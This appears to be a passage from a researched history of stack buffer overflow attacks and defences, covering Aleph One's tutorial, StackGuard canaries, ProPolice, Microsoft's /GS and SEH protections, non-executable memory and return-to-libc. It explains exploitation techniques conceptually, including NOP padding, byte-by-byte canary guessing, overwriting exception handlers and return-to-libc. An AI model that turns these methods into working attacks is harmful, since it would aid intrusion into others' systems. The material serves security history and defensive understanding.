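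With padding, the attacker doesn't need to know the shellcode's exact address. The attacker puts a run of do-nothing instructions in front of the shellcode, as in the 1988 worm, so the return address only has to point somewhere in that run. Aleph One explained the trick in a form that others could reuse.

The tutorial's example shows how much padding helped. Every program's stack started at the same address, and most programs put no more than a few thousand bytes on it, so an attacker knew roughly where to look. Without padding, the guess still had to be correct to the byte, which Aleph One estimated would take a hundred tries at best and a couple of thousand at worst. In the improved version, padding took up half of a 612-byte string, so about 300 different addresses would work instead of one. If the code might be anywhere within 2,000 bytes, seven guesses spaced 300 bytes apart would cover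 the range. Aleph One succeeded on the first try and reckoned that the odds had improved a hundredfold. The attack on xterm took fewer than a dozen tries.

This tolerance also mattered to defenders. Small differences between machines had limited the 1988 worm and still gave some protection nearly ten years later. Cowan and colleagues found that most exploits in circulation were brittle, and that just changing how a compiler arranges function calls would stop most of them. But they warned that attackers could easily use the tutorial's two tricks to write exploits that tolerated small changes in layout, so a lasting defence had to do more than make such changes.

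### How common did overflows become?

In January 1998, Cowan and colleagues wrote that "cook-book" descriptions had made overflow exploits quite easy to construct, citing mudge's notes, Aleph One's tutorial and a 1997 paper by Nathan Smith. They wrote that an attacker only had to find a poorly protected buffer in a privileged program and build the exploit, and that people had reported hundreds of such exploits in recent years.

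Other figures from the period show that overflows were very common. A 1997 newsletter that Cowan and colleagues quote ranked them as the most common problem reported in May, with attacks that degrade a service a distant second. In April of that year, Nate Smith (1997) estimated in *Smashing the Stack* that nine out of ten new vulnerabilities on Bugtraq and similar channels were buffer overflows. Nine of the 13 advisories CERT issued in 1998 involved overflows.

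These figures count different things, and one of them is only an impression. More importantly, none comes with a comparable figure for the years before the tutorial, so they can't show how much it added. The only evidence for that is people's recollections. In later lecture slides on the history of StackGuard, Cowan describes overflow attacks as known but not widely exploited before the tutorial and "rampant" afterwards. He also dates the tutorial to August 1996, three months too early.

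Huger's account is closer to the events and more specific. It describes two waves on Bugtraq. The first began with splitvt in December 1995, and the second came after the tutorial, when another family of shellcode flooded the list. This fits Aleph One's own remark that attacks had been rising for months, with splitvt among the examples. The tutorial probably enlarged a wave already under way. Newsham (1997), replying to Smith on Bugtraq, already referred in passing to the "cookie-cutter stack overflows that you see today".

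### The argument over cause

Defences followed soon after the exploits, and people still disagree about why. One argument took place in 2008 under *Buffer Overflows and History*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends. In the post, Adam Shostack used the overflow as an example of the harm secrecy does. Shostack wrote that the attack was understood by 1972 at the latest, but that people built defences into compilers and operating systems only after Aleph One discussed it openly. By 2008 those defences were widespread, and stack-smashing attacks were getting hard to find. In the comments, Shostack argued that if Aleph One's paper had come out in 1985, most of the defences would have been in place when the internet arrived. Shostack updated the post in May 2026, but only to add a reference to the hardware protection on the Burroughs B5000.

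An anonymous commenter accepted the general case against secrecy but doubted that the tutorial was the best example. The commenter agreed that it had been eye-opening, because earlier papers had not made clear how easily an attacker could inject and run code. But the commenter said it also seemed to have led to a tremendous increase in attacks, and that those attacks, rather than the tutorial itself, might have stimulated the work on defences. "I'm not sure how we would tell", the commenter wrote, and suggested that a flaw in the internet's naming system was a clearer example. Steve Bellovin had kept a paper about that flaw private, but attackers learned of it anyway, and the delay probably held back defences. Shostack agreed that the tutorial had led to a massive and unfortunate rise in attacks, but replied that such attacks were now in decline.

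Another commenter, Pete, questioned whether there had been a secret, since Spafford and others had written about the overflow after the 1988 worm. Pete also thought the costs had been many times higher after the tutorial than before it.

Neither Pete nor Shostack put figures on these costs. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be misleading. The internet had many more machines to attack in 1999 than in 1994, so attacks would probably have cost more even if nobody had published a tutorial.

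### What the dates show

At least one defence came too early for the tutorial to have prompted it. By July 1995, even before mudge's notes, Richard Jones and Paul Kelly had a version of the gcc compiler with full bounds checking for C. It slowed programs too much to be practical for ordinary use.

The next defence came in the same month as the tutorial, but in response to a particular exploit. Somebody had posted a program on Bugtraq that gave any user full control of certain Sun workstations. David Trueman, a systems manager at Dalhousie University, asked other Sun administrators for help. On 19 November 1996, he passed on their advice in *SUMMARY: root shell on Solaris 2.5* (Trueman, 1996). It included a script by Casper Dik of Sun that changed the running operating system to make the stack non-executable. Dik presented the script as an example, not a supported product, and warned that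 it might break some programs.

Five months later, a programmer using the name Solar Designer did something similar for Linux. In *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission*, Solar Designer (1997) explained the work by saying that no such patch seemed to exist and that one would stop most overflow exploits. The message does not mention the tutorial. Cowan and colleagues announced StackGuard, which checks return addresses for damage, on Bugtraq in December 1997. They stressed that hundreds of attacks had come to light and that new ones kept appearing despite the patches.

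Smith is the only defender who directly credits the article. In the April 1997 post, Smith wrote that it "got me started a few months back" on comparing ways to prevent overflows. Smith also credited a number of high-profile cases with making people aware of the problem. Despite Smith's interest in prevention, Cowan and colleagues listed Smith's paper among the cook-books for attackers.

The order of events fits both explanations. After the 1988 worm, eight years passed without a practical general defence for ordinary Unix machines. Then Dik, Solar Designer and Cowan's group all released one within 13 months of the tutorial, as we would expect if Shostack is right. But the tutorial came about a year after splitvt, while attacks were rising, so defenders would have had good reason to act without it.

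The two explanations also overlap. The exploit that prompted Trueman's question was both an attack and a publication, and so were most of the others on Bugtraq. Publication also helped defenders test their work, whatever their motives. Cowan and colleagues tested StackGuard by attacking vulnerable programs with real exploits, most of which they had found on Bugtraq or elsewhere on the web. If everyone had been as cautious as CERT about publishing exploits, they would have had far fewer to test with.

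### Would publication in 1985 have helped?

Some evidence supports Shostack's claim about 1985. StackGuard didn't need new hardware. It changed fewer than 100 lines of an existing compiler, and according to Cowan's slides, one intern wrote the prototype in a few days. A similar check would probably have been possible years earlier if someone had seen the need.

But 1988 comes close to testing the claim, and the result does not support it. Spafford's report made the attack public and programmers on Usenet discussed general defences, but nobody built one for the machines the worm had hit. Shostack could fairly answer that the people who analysed the worm withheld their code, so others had no working instructions to follow. But that changes the argument from one about secrecy in general to one about such instructions, which help attackers most directly.

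Even after the tutorial, developers who knew about buffer overflows did not always adopt defences against them. Snarskii (1997) wrote on Bugtraq about sending the developers of FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, a change to the standard C library that checked the stack for damage after risky copying functions. Snarskii measured a slowdown of about 1%, but the code had to be in assembly language, which tied it to one type of processor. The developers did not adopt it. If a defence with such a small slowdown could be passed over during a wave of attacks, it is hard to be confident that vendors in 1985 would have adopted one before the wave began.

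### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The Bugtraq archives probably still hold some evidence that might help. Someone could calculate what share of the exploits posted there each month from 1993 to 1998 were new overflow exploits. A steep rise between December 1995 and October 1996 that then continued would suggest that the tutorial made little difference to the number of attacks, while a sudden jump in the months after November 1996 would suggest that it contributed.

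The shellcode offers a more direct test. Attackers copied it from one another, and Huger could tell whether a family came from splitvt or from Aleph One. Tracing these families through later exploits would show how many attackers relied on the tutorial, although it would miss those who learned from the explanation and then wrote their own code. Another test would be to compare systems for which the tutorial supplied shellcode with those for which it did not.

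None of this would show what motivated the defenders. To learn that, historians would need the defenders' early drafts, emails and version histories, or more statements like Smith's. Dik's script is a good place to start, because Trueman's message shows only that it existed by 19 November 1996. If Dik wrote it before that month, the tutorial did not influence it.

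## How does a stack canary work, and what did the first tests show?

In December 1997, Cowan's group announced StackGuard, a defence that extends the gcc compiler to add stack canaries to a program. In their January 1998 paper, they complained that the usual protection was "patchy", because each patch removed one overflow from one program and left many others.

They chose to defend the stack instead because they conjectured that a program has fewer data structures worth defending than it exposes to attackers. If so, guarding the critical ones should be easier than finding every badly checked input. They started with the return address because most attacks aimed at it.

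### How the check works

A stack canary takes its name from the birds that Welsh miners carried underground to warn them of gas. The compiler adds instructions to each function to place the canary and check it:

1. When the program starts, it fills a table with random 32-bit values. Each function has its own entry.
2. When a function begins, it copies its value from the table to the stack, directly below the return address.
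3. The function does its normal work, including any unsafe copying.
4. Just before returning, the function compares the copy on the stack with the value in the table.
5. If the two match, the function returns as usual. If they differ, it jumps to a handler that stops the program.

In the earlier example, a 24-byte string overflowed a 16-byte buffer and replaced the return address. With StackGuard, the canary occupies that position and the return address is four bytes further on. The same string now changes the canary, and the program stops. A 28-byte string reaches the return address, but only after overwriting the canary.

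A stack canary works because an overflow normally writes consecutive bytes in ascending order, so it cannot reach the return address without overwriting the four-byte canary before it. Cowan and colleagues knew that if a program copies an array of records with unused gaps between them, the canary might fall into a gap and survive, but they expected this to be rare and hard to exploit. An attacker who controls a pointer can also write directly to the return address without touching the canary.

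The canary must be random because an attacker who knew its value could put it in the right place in the overflowing string. The check would then pass, and the function would return to the attacker's address. If the program generates a new canary each time it runs, an attacker cannot learn the value on the victim's machine by studying another copy of the program.

The paper also describes a stricter version, MemGuard, which makes the return address read-only while the function runs. Processors set permissions for whole pages of memory, so MemGuard has to intercept every write to a protected page and carry out the harmless ones itself. Each of those writes takes about 1,800 times as long as a normal one. To reduce this delay, the group used four debugging registers in the Pentium processor to watch the four most recent return addresses. They suggested running a service with canaries and restarting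 it with MemGuard after an attack, so that someone who kept guessing canaries could slow the service down but not break in.

### Eight attacks, before and after

Cowan and colleagues tested whether StackGuard would stop attacks it was not specifically designed to stop. They collected eight vulnerable programs and a working exploit for each. They installed each program with its usual rights and attacked it, then recompiled its unchanged source code with StackGuard and attacked it again.

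| Program | Unprotected | With canaries | With MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| dip, elm, Samba, umount, zgv | root shell | program halts | program halts |
| wwwcount | shell with the web server's rights | program halts | program halts |
| SuperProbe | root shell | halts irregularly; adjusted attack gets a root shell | program halts |
| Perl | root shell | halts irregularly; adjusted attack gets a root shell | root shell |

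The canary version stopped all eight attacks as published, but it stopped two of them by luck. The SuperProbe exploit overwrote a function pointer, a stored address that the program later calls, so it did not need to change a return address. It failed because the canaries had shifted the stack's layout. The Perl exploit changed data outside the stack, and it failed because StackGuard's table of canaries happened to have moved those data. Once the researchers adjusted the two attacks to the new layout, both produced a root shell. A similar mismatch in layout had protected Sun workstations from the 1988 overflow.

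Recompiling umount alone with StackGuard did not stop the attack, because the flaw was in the C library. The group had to recompile the library with StackGuard too.

The Samba and wwwcount tests are the best evidence that StackGuard would work on unknown bugs. Their flaws became public after the group had built the compiler, so nobody could have tuned StackGuard to them. But both exploits seem to have been ordinary attacks on a return address, so the tests don't show whether StackGuard would stop a new kind of attack.

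The sample was small, partly because CERT and similar bodies withheld exploits and partly because vulnerable source code tended to disappear once a fixed version came out. The group began archiving old versions for future tests. They later compiled a whole Linux distribution, Red Hat 5.1, with StackGuard and used it for over a year. When exploits appeared for two more programs, XFree86 and lsof, StackGuard stopped both.

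### What did it cost?

The canary adds seven instructions to each function call, so the relative slowdown depends on how much work the function does. Cowan and colleagues measured the worst case with a function that only added one to a counter. Half a billion calls took 35.1 seconds without StackGuard and 60.2 seconds with it. After subtracting the time for the counting, they put the overhead at 125% per call. Functions that took an argument had overheads of 69% and 80%.

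Real programs do more work between function calls, which reduces the relative slowdown. A copy of the gcc compiler protected by StackGuard took about 7% longer to compile a small program. The program ctags, which indexes source code, slowed down more, taking 80% longer on a small set of files and 42% longer on a large one. MemGuard was far slower, and even the version that used only the debugging registers more than tripled gcc's running time.

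The authors considered the canary's overhead acceptable because only privileged programs needed it, and those programs used little of a machine's processing time. With the canary in place, the fix for an overflow could wait for the next release, and administrators no longer had to rush to install patches several times a month.

### The argument on Bugtraq

Objections arrived the day after the announcement. Newsham pointed out that StackGuard protected only the return address, while an overflow could change any data in its path. Newsham gave three examples:

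- A program notes who the user is, switches to root to open a file, and then switches back. If the file's contents overflow a buffer into the note, the program may remain root.
- An overflow changes a pointer through which the program is about to write, and so lets the attacker change four bytes anywhere in memory.
- An overflow changes the text of a command that the program is about to run.

Steve Bellovin of AT&T added a real example from an early version of Unix, in which the flag that recorded whether a user had logged in was next to an input buffer. This may be the flaw in the login program that Nagle had recalled after the 1988 worm.

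Newsham preferred to fix the underlying bugs and disliked proposals that claimed to be a "silver bullet", but conceded that such proposals would "buy time until attackers get more sophisticated in their exploits". Theo de Raadt of OpenBSD, another free version of Unix, did not expect a "magic solution" either and planned to keep fixing bugs. But he noted that a compiler could defeat the first example by placing the buffer above the saved identity, so that the overflow moved away from it. ProPolice, a later compiler extension, used this idea in a general defence.

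Cowan replied the same day and agreed that StackGuard did not eliminate overflow attacks. But it had stopped most of the previous year's Bugtraq exploits for which Cowan could find both a script and the vulnerable source code. Cowan also agreed that bug-free code would be better, but saw no sign that reports of overflows were slowing down. StackGuard could also help with the repairs, because every alarm was a sign that a program might contain an unknown flaw, and the announcement had asked users to report these alarms.

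Both had a point. Newsham was describing attacks that remained possible, while Cowan was describing the ones people were using. How much protection StackGuard gave depended on how quickly attackers would switch to the attacks Newsham described.

### Which attacks did it cover?

By 2000, Cowan's group had set out the gaps, sorting attacks by what the overflow changed and where the attacker's code was. The defences they compared included the non-executable stack, which Solar Designer had built for Linux, and PointGuard, their own plan to put canaries next to function pointers and other stored code addresses. PointGuard existed only as an early prototype.

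| What the overflow changes | Code injected on the stack | Code injected elsewhere | Code already in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return address | StackGuard, non-executable stack | StackGuard | StackGuard |
| Function pointer or similar code address | non-executable stack, PointGuard | PointGuard | PointGuard |
| Other variables | non-executable stack, PointGuard added by hand | PointGuard added by hand | PointGuard added by hand |

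StackGuard covers the first row, regardless of where the code is. The non-executable stack covers the first column, no matter what the overflow changes. Both cover the classic attack. The two defenses were compatible, and together they covered more than either did alone. Most of Newsham's examples belong in the bottom row, where a programmer would have had to mark each sensitive variable by hand.

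### How hard is a canary to guess?

A 32-bit canary has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Cowan argued on Bugtraq that guessing was impractical because a wrong guess stopped the program and the next run chose a new value. Cowan wrote that four billion attempts would succeed with a probability approaching one. A subscriber called Kragen corrected this a few hours later. If the program chooses a new value from N possibilities for each attempt, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the attacker would have about a 63% chance of success. At a thousand attempts a second, this many attempts would take about 50 days, and nearly every one would set off an alarm.

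The first release's canaries were less random than this calculation assumes. In a second reply, Cowan explained that they came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time of day. Such a generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting point. If the clock counted in whole seconds, an attacker who knew the hour in which a program started would have only 3,600 sequences to consider. Cowan offered to use a better source of randomness in a later release.

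Many Unix servers handle each connection in a child process that starts with a copy of the parent's memory, including its canary. If the child crashes, the parent creates another with the same canary, so an attacker can rule out each wrong guess. Ruling out whole values only halves the average number of attempts, but guessing one byte at a time reduces it far more.

An attacker who controls exactly where the overflow ends can change only the first byte of the canary. A wrong guess crashes the child process and drops the connection. A correct guess leaves the canary unchanged, so the server answers normally. After at most 256 attempts, the attacker knows that byte and can start on the next. Finding all four bytes this way takes at most 1,024 attempts, compared with up to about 4.3 billion if the attacker had to guess them all at once.

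| How the attacker guesses | Average attempts | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits at once, new value after each failure | about 4.3 billion | no limit |
| 32 bits at once, same value throughout | about 2.1 billion | about 4.3 billion |
| Four bytes, one at a time, same value throughout | about 514 | 1,024 |
| Seven bytes, one at a time, same value throughout | about 900 | 1,792 |

The last row applies to current 64-bit Linux systems, whose canaries contain seven random bytes and a zero. The longer canary makes guessing the whole value impractical but adds little protection against guessing it one byte at a time. Cowan's argument holds for a service that starts afresh for each connection, but not for one that copies itself.

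*Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (Liljestrand, Gauhar and colleagues, 2019) lists several proposed repairs. DynaGuard and DCR give each child process a new canary, but they have to find and replace the old canaries on the copied stack, which slows programs considerably. A later design avoids the replacement by combining the canary with a random mask. Monitoring for crashes can also help, since even the quick attack usually causes hundreds of them.

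### Canaries that an attacker can know but not copy

An attacker may be able to read the canary instead of guessing it. Newsham described an information leak in which the attacker fills a buffer right up to the canary and then makes the program print the buffer in an error message. C prints a string until it reaches a zero byte, so the message may include the canary. Cowan replied that this attack required a second flaw, and that each function had its own canary value.

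Cowan's group later added terminator canaries, which do not need to be secret. They consist of characters that end a string or a line, such as zero and newline. An attacker who knows the value still cannot write it with `strcpy`, which stops copying at the zero. Printing stops there too, so the error message in Newsham's example would end before it revealed anything further. But an attacker can write the known value with a function that copies a fixed number of bytes, because it does not stop at a zero. The Linux canary combines the random and terminator types by replacing one random byte with a zero.

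StackGuard also added a canary that combined a random number with the return address. If an attacker uses a corrupted pointer to change the return address directly, the canary is unchanged but no longer matches the address. The mismatch exposes this use of the pointer in Newsham's second example, but the attacker could still use the pointer to overwrite something else.

### ProPolice rearranges the stack

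Etoh and Yoda (2000), in *ProPolice*, a report from IBM's Tokyo laboratory, kept the canary but changed what surrounded it. From higher addresses to lower ones, the two layouts compare as follows:

| StackGuard | ProPolice |
|---|---|
| return address | return address |
| canary | saved frame pointer |
| saved frame pointer | canary |
| buffers and other variables, in any order | buffers |
| | other variables, and copies of vulnerable arguments |

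StackGuard's canary did not protect the saved frame pointer, so the twenty-byte string in the earlier example would still change the pointer without touching the canary. ProPolice put the canary below both the saved frame pointer and the return address.

ProPolice also moved the buffers next to the canary and put pointers and other variables below them. Overflows run upwards, away from those variables. C's calling rules fix the position of a function's arguments above the return address, so ProPolice copied vulnerable arguments below the buffers and made the function use the copies.

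Etoh and Yoda tested ProPolice against four exploits, and it detected all of them. One was the SuperProbe exploit that had defeated StackGuard's canaries after an adjustment. Their Perl exploit attacked a return address, so it was apparently not the one that had troubled Cowan's group. C does not let a compiler reorder the members of a structure, so under the new layout a buffer inside a structure could still overflow into a pointer beside it.

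To save time, ProPolice protected only functions with character arrays, which were fewer than 10% of the functions in most of the programs its developers examined. The greatest slowdown they measured for a single call was 8%. That figure can't be compared with StackGuard's 125%, because their test function copied and compared strings, while Cowan's did almost nothing. In their side-by-side tests, ProPolice slowed a Perl benchmark by 4% and ctags by 1%, while StackGuard slowed them by 8% and 3%.

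Etoh wrote in *machine independent protection from stack-smashing attack*, a message to a security list, that ProPolice would fall back to a terminator canary on systems without a source of random numbers. Etoh considered this as safe as a random canary, provided that the canary also protected the saved frame pointer.

### Microsoft's version and the way around it

Microsoft introduced a similar check in its 2002 C++ compiler. Programmers turn it on with the /GS switch, and Microsoft calls the canary a cookie. Critics attacked the check on Bugtraq almost at once. Bray, a Microsoft programmer, replied on 14 February that the feature was not vulnerable (Bray 2002, *In response to alleged vulnerabilities in Microsoft Visual C++ security checks feature*). He wrote more candidly in a later Microsoft post, *Security Improvements to the Whidbey Compiler*, that by the end of 2001 the team had seen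 that attackers could often get around the checks.

The team's fixes resembled ProPolice's. The 2003 compiler moved buffers above other local variables, and the next version copied vulnerable arguments to where an overflow couldn't reach them. Without the copying, an overflow could change an argument that specified where the function would store a result. The attacker could then make the function overwrite the reference cookie with a predictable value, and the comparison would succeed.

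Neither change stopped attackers from taking control before the function returns, which is when it checks its cookie. On 32-bit Windows, they could do this using exceptions, which are errors or other unusual events that interrupt the normal order of instructions. Windows finds the code to handle an exception by following a chain of records on the stack, each of which contains the address of a handler and a link to the next record. An overflow can replace a handler's address with one the attacker chooses. If the attacker then causes an error before the function returns, Windows jumps to that address.

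The Code Red worm exploited exception handling in 2001. *Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism of Microsoft Windows 2003* (Litchfield, 2003) then described several ways to bypass the protection in what was then Microsoft's newest server system.

Microsoft's first answer was SafeSEH (SEH stands for structured exception handling). The compiler lists a program's legitimate handlers, and Windows blocks jumps to any others. But a program usually loads several modules, separate files of code that may come from different companies. Microsoft's *Software Defense* explains that if a module has no list, Windows accepts any address inside it so that old software keeps working. A single old browser plug-in could therefore reopen the hole even after Microsoft had recompiled most of Windows.

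skape (2006), in *Preventing the Exploitation of SEH Overwrites*, proposed a defence that did not require anyone to recompile anything. Microsoft later released one that also worked on existing programs, called SEHOP (Structured Exception Handler Overwrite Protection). Microsoft's *Preventing the Exploitation of Structured Exception Handler (SEH) Overwrites with SEHOP* (2009) places its release in Windows Server 2008 and the first service pack for Windows Vista.

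SEHOP puts a known record at the end of the chain of exception handlers. When an exception occurs, Windows follows the links and checks that they lead to this record before it calls a handler. An overflow that replaces a handler's address also damages the link beside it, so the chain no longer reaches that record. The link serves as a canary, but Windows checks it when an exception occurs rather than when the function returns. An attacker who knows the right addresses could rebuild the chain, so SEHOP works better when those addresses are unpredictable. Windows 8.1 made rebuilding the chain harder by choosing the final handler at random from 64 possibilities each time a program started.

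### Two flaws that /GS did not stop

Microsoft's *GS cookie protection* (2009) describes two serious failures of the cookie. The first, reported in bulletin MS08-067, was in code that simplified file paths. One function, which had a cookie, held the path in a buffer and called a second function to remove parts such as "..". The second function had no cookie because it had no buffer of its own. While searching backwards for a slash, it could go past the start of the buffer and then write the attacker's data over its own return address, which gave the attacker control when it returned. The first function's cookie did not catch this because it was past the other end of the buffer, and the first function could not check it until the second one finished.

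The other flaw, MS07-017, was an ordinary overflow in the code that loaded animated cursors. A cookie would have detected it, but the compiler had not added one. To save time, the compiler added cookies mainly to functions with character arrays, and this buffer was a structure of numbers. Microsoft responded by applying stricter checks to several Windows components that read complex data.

Better coverage would probably have prevented the second attack but not the first. Microsoft's later compilers widened the coverage, and also removed cookies where they could prove that every write stayed in bounds. Even so, /GS typically checked fewer than 10% of functions in 2013. In *Visual C++ Support for Stack-Based Buffer Protection*, Brais (2017) applied the strict setting to whole programs and found a maximum slowdown of 1.4%.

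### Canaries beside newer hardware

Recent processors can keep a second copy of each return address in protected memory, called a shadow stack. The processor compares the two copies when a function returns and stops the program if they differ. Like MemGuard, a shadow stack protects the return address without relying on a secret value, but it is much faster.

Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2024), in *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*, tested whether shadow stacks make canaries unnecessary. They ran thousands of small, deliberately flawed programs under two compilers and several settings. Across all the settings, the shadow stack caught 1,217 cases that canaries missed, but failed to catch 163 that canaries caught. The usual canary setting, which protects functions with local arrays and some others, slowed two sets of benchmark programs by an average of 0.09% and 0.42%. Putting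 canaries in every function slowed them by 2.18% and 3.21%.

Much of the difference in detection came from where the compiler placed the buffers. Depuydt and colleagues changed one compiler to order variables as if it were adding canaries, but left the canaries out. The shadow stack then caught more overflows with about the same overhead. They caution that their test programs contain accidental errors, not deliberate attempts to get around the defence.

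## How do non-executable memory and address randomisation work, and why do they need each other?

Non-executable memory (DEP) and address randomisation (ASLR) each remove one of the four conditions for a classic stack exploit. An attacker who can't inject code can still reuse code already in the program, but only if they know where it is. DEP therefore works much better with ASLR.

### Page permissions

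An operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a table that records where each page is and what the program may do with it. If a program tries to write to a read-only page, the processor interrupts it and passes control to the operating system, which normally ends the program.

Many processors also have an execute permission. The system can then make a program's code executable but not writable, and its stack, heap and other data writable but not executable. In the earlier example, a 24-byte string changed the return address to 0x0012ff48, inside the buffer. With DEP, the string still overwrites the return address and the function returns to the buffer. But the buffer is on a non-executable page, so the processor does not run the first injected instruction, and the program stops.

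PaX, a project that added defences to Linux, treated non-executable memory as a form of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights it needs. Under that principle, data that never needs to run as code should not be executable.

On the 32-bit x86 processors in most personal computers, page tables had no separate execute permission, so a program could execute any memory it could read. Defenders needed workarounds to make memory non-executable on these machines.

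### Solar Designer's patch of 1997

x86 processors did have segments, which are ranges of addresses with a limit that the processor enforces. Linux made little use of them, and a program's code, data and stack segments all covered the same three gigabytes. In April 1997, Solar Designer lowered the limit of the code segment to 2.75 gigabytes. The stack was above that line, at the top of the program's memory, so a program could still read and write it but could no longer run anything there.

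The heap and the program's global variables were below the line, so they stayed executable. Solar Designer warned in the announcement that an attacker could put shellcode there instead, or might find suitable code already in the program.

The patch also had to cope with legitimate programs that ran code on the stack. Chase had mentioned two such cases on Usenet in 1988, and both came up again. The first was signals, the messages the system uses to interrupt a running program. When Linux delivered a signal, it put a few instructions on the stack that would later return control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Miller (1997), in *Re: 2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*, objected that every existing Linux program relied on this. Even typing `ls` to list files leads to a signal, because the system notifies the shell when the command has finished.

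Solar Designer's patch already accommodated signals by switching the program to the full-length code segment while it handled one, so an overflow inside a signal handler remained exploitable.

The other case was a gcc compiler feature that lets programmers define one function inside another. If a program passes the address of such a function to other code, it first writes a short piece of code, called a trampoline, to the stack. *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec* (Solar Designer, 1997), posted a day after the first patch, offered a way to tell trampolines from attacks. When a program tried to run code on the stack, the kernel checked which instruction had made the jump. If it was a return, the kernel ended the program. Otherwise, the kernel made the program's stack executable for the rest of its run.

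This worked because the usual attack overwrites a return address, whereas compiled C code reaches a trampoline through a call. It also interrupted a program at most once per run. But an attack that reached its code through a call would switch the protection off. Solar Designer knew of one such attack, a personal exploit for SuperProbe that overwrote a function pointer. The SuperProbe attack in the StackGuard tests worked the same way.

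A month later, Solar Designer released a version in *Non-executable stack* (1997) that also logged attempted exploits. It added a flag to program files so that administrators could treat individual programs differently.

### Return-to-libc

In *Non-executable stack patch* (June 1997), Solar Designer told Linux developers that an attacker could get around the patch, and that the best way was probably to return into libc, the standard C library. Almost every Unix program loads libc, and its code has to be executable.

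Solar Designer's *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997) followed in August with two working examples, one attacking lpr, a printing program, and the other a terminal program. Both used the library function `system`, which runs whatever command it receives. The overflow in lpr replaced the return address with the address of `system` and supplied the address of the shell's name, which was also in the library. When the vulnerable function returned, the processor ran `system` and the attacker got a shell. The attack on the terminal program reached `system` through a function pointer instead of the return address. Both attacks supplied addresses but no shellcode, so a non-executable stack could not block them.

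Gathman had described the idea in 1988, and developers had discussed it on a Linux mailing list a few months before Solar Designer's message. But nobody on the list had produced a working exploit.

The same message included a partial fix, which loaded shared libraries at addresses that contain a zero byte. As with a terminator canary, functions such as `strcpy` stopped copying at the zero, so an attacker could write one such address at the end of the string but could not add the argument that `system` needs after it. Solar Designer admitted that someone might still find a harmful function that needed no argument, and advised administrators to keep fixing known bugs and use the patch against unknown ones.

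In January 1998, Wojtczuk reported at least two general and fairly easy ways around the fixed version in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch* (1998). The fix had moved the libraries, but the program's own table for calling library functions was still at an ordinary address. Solar Designer replied in a short FAQ that attackers could bypass the patch, that there was still a reason to use it, and that administrators should fix known overflows anyway.

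### Was a bypassable defence worth having?

Linus Torvalds, who led the development of Linux, did not think so. In August 1998 the developer Alan Cox mentioned having run machines with the patch for months. Torvalds (1998) replied on the kernel mailing list that the patch was "a classic example of security by obscurity". He argued that it would do nothing once somebody published an exploit that jumped into a library. Griffiths (2000), in *Re: announcing PaX*, quoted another message from that month in which Torvalds described the attack in a few lines and called it "fairly trivial". Torvalds wrote that an attacker only had to know where the system loaded the library by default.

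In August 2003, Solar Designer pointed out on Bugtraq that the working exploits had appeared a year before Torvalds's message. Solar Designer thought people on both sides exaggerated. A non-executable stack gives attackers extra work and often makes remote attacks less reliable, without slowing programs down, but it does not fix any vulnerability or make one impossible to exploit. Remote attacks become less reliable partly because the attacker needs to know the exact version of the victim's library and may have to guess it, while an attacker with an account on the machine can look it up.

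Torvalds was right that the patch would not stop someone who set out to defeat it. But his objection depended on libraries having a default location, and ASLR later removed that default.

### PaX, W^X and the NX bit

The patch covered only the stack. In October 2000, PaX released a way to make any page of data non-executable on x86 processors, even though their page tables had no such permission. It used a quirk of the hardware. To avoid consulting the page table every time, a processor keeps recently used entries in a small cache, and from the Pentium onwards Intel's processors had one cache for fetching instructions and another for reading and writing data. PaX describes the method, which works as follows:

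1. The kernel marks a data page as off limits to ordinary programs.
2. When the program first touches the page, the processor interrupts it and calls the kernel.
3. The kernel compares the address the program wanted with the address of the instruction it was running. If they are the same, the program was trying to run the page as code, and the kernel ends it.
4. If they differ, the program only wanted to read or write data. The kernel opens the page briefly, lets the processor load the entry into the data cache, and closes it again.

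As long as the entry stays in the data cache, the program can use the page's data without another interruption. Trying to run the page uses the instruction cache, which has no such entry, so control returns to the kernel. The extra interruptions slowed programs down. PaX also offered a second method based on segments.

Programs can ask the operating system to make data executable, and an attacker who can call existing functions can make the same request. PaX therefore also refused to make non-executable pages executable, and refused to create file mappings that were both writable and executable. These restrictions broke programs that generate code as they run, so administrators could exempt such programs individually.

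OpenBSD's developers worked on the same problem from 2002 and called their rule W^X, "write xor execute": a page may be writable or executable but not both. Theo de Raadt later wrote that they had not known anyone else was working on it. They began with processors that had an execute permission, such as SPARC and Alpha. De Raadt (2003) explained in *Re: Buffer overflow prevention* that x86 was harder because a segment limit divides memory at only one point, while a program with shared libraries has alternating regions of code and data. OpenBSD changed the layout so that all the code was low in memory and all the data was high, then set the limit between them. De Raadt considered a limit that protected only the stack useless without something like ProPolice.

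OpenBSD's rule was at first only a default, since programs could still request memory that was both writable and executable. According to *Mandatory W^X in userland* on isopenbsdsecu.re, a site critical of OpenBSD's security work, de Raadt objected in 2003 that PaX's stricter rule broke the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, but in 2016 he made OpenBSD refuse such requests by default.

New hardware eventually made these tricks unnecessary. AMD added a no-execute bit, NX, to the page tables of its Athlon 64 and Opteron processors, and OSNews reported that Intel, Transmeta and VIA had also announced support for it. When the bit is set, the processor itself will not run code from that page. Microsoft introduced its use of the bit in Windows XP Service Pack 2 under the name Data Execution Prevention.

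DEP still caused compatibility problems. Andersen and Abella (2004) explain in *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the service pack that 32-bit Windows could use the NX bit only in a processor mode with larger page-table entries, intended for machines with more than four gigabytes of memory. Some hardware drivers altered page-table entries directly and expected the old size, and some computers failed to start in this mode. Programs that generated code also had to request executable memory explicitly. By default, 32-bit Windows therefore applied DEP only to a limited set of its own files and to programs that opted in.

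Microsoft also used the name "software-enforced DEP" for its checks on exception handlers. These checks work on any processor, but they don't make data non-executable.

### Return-oriented programming

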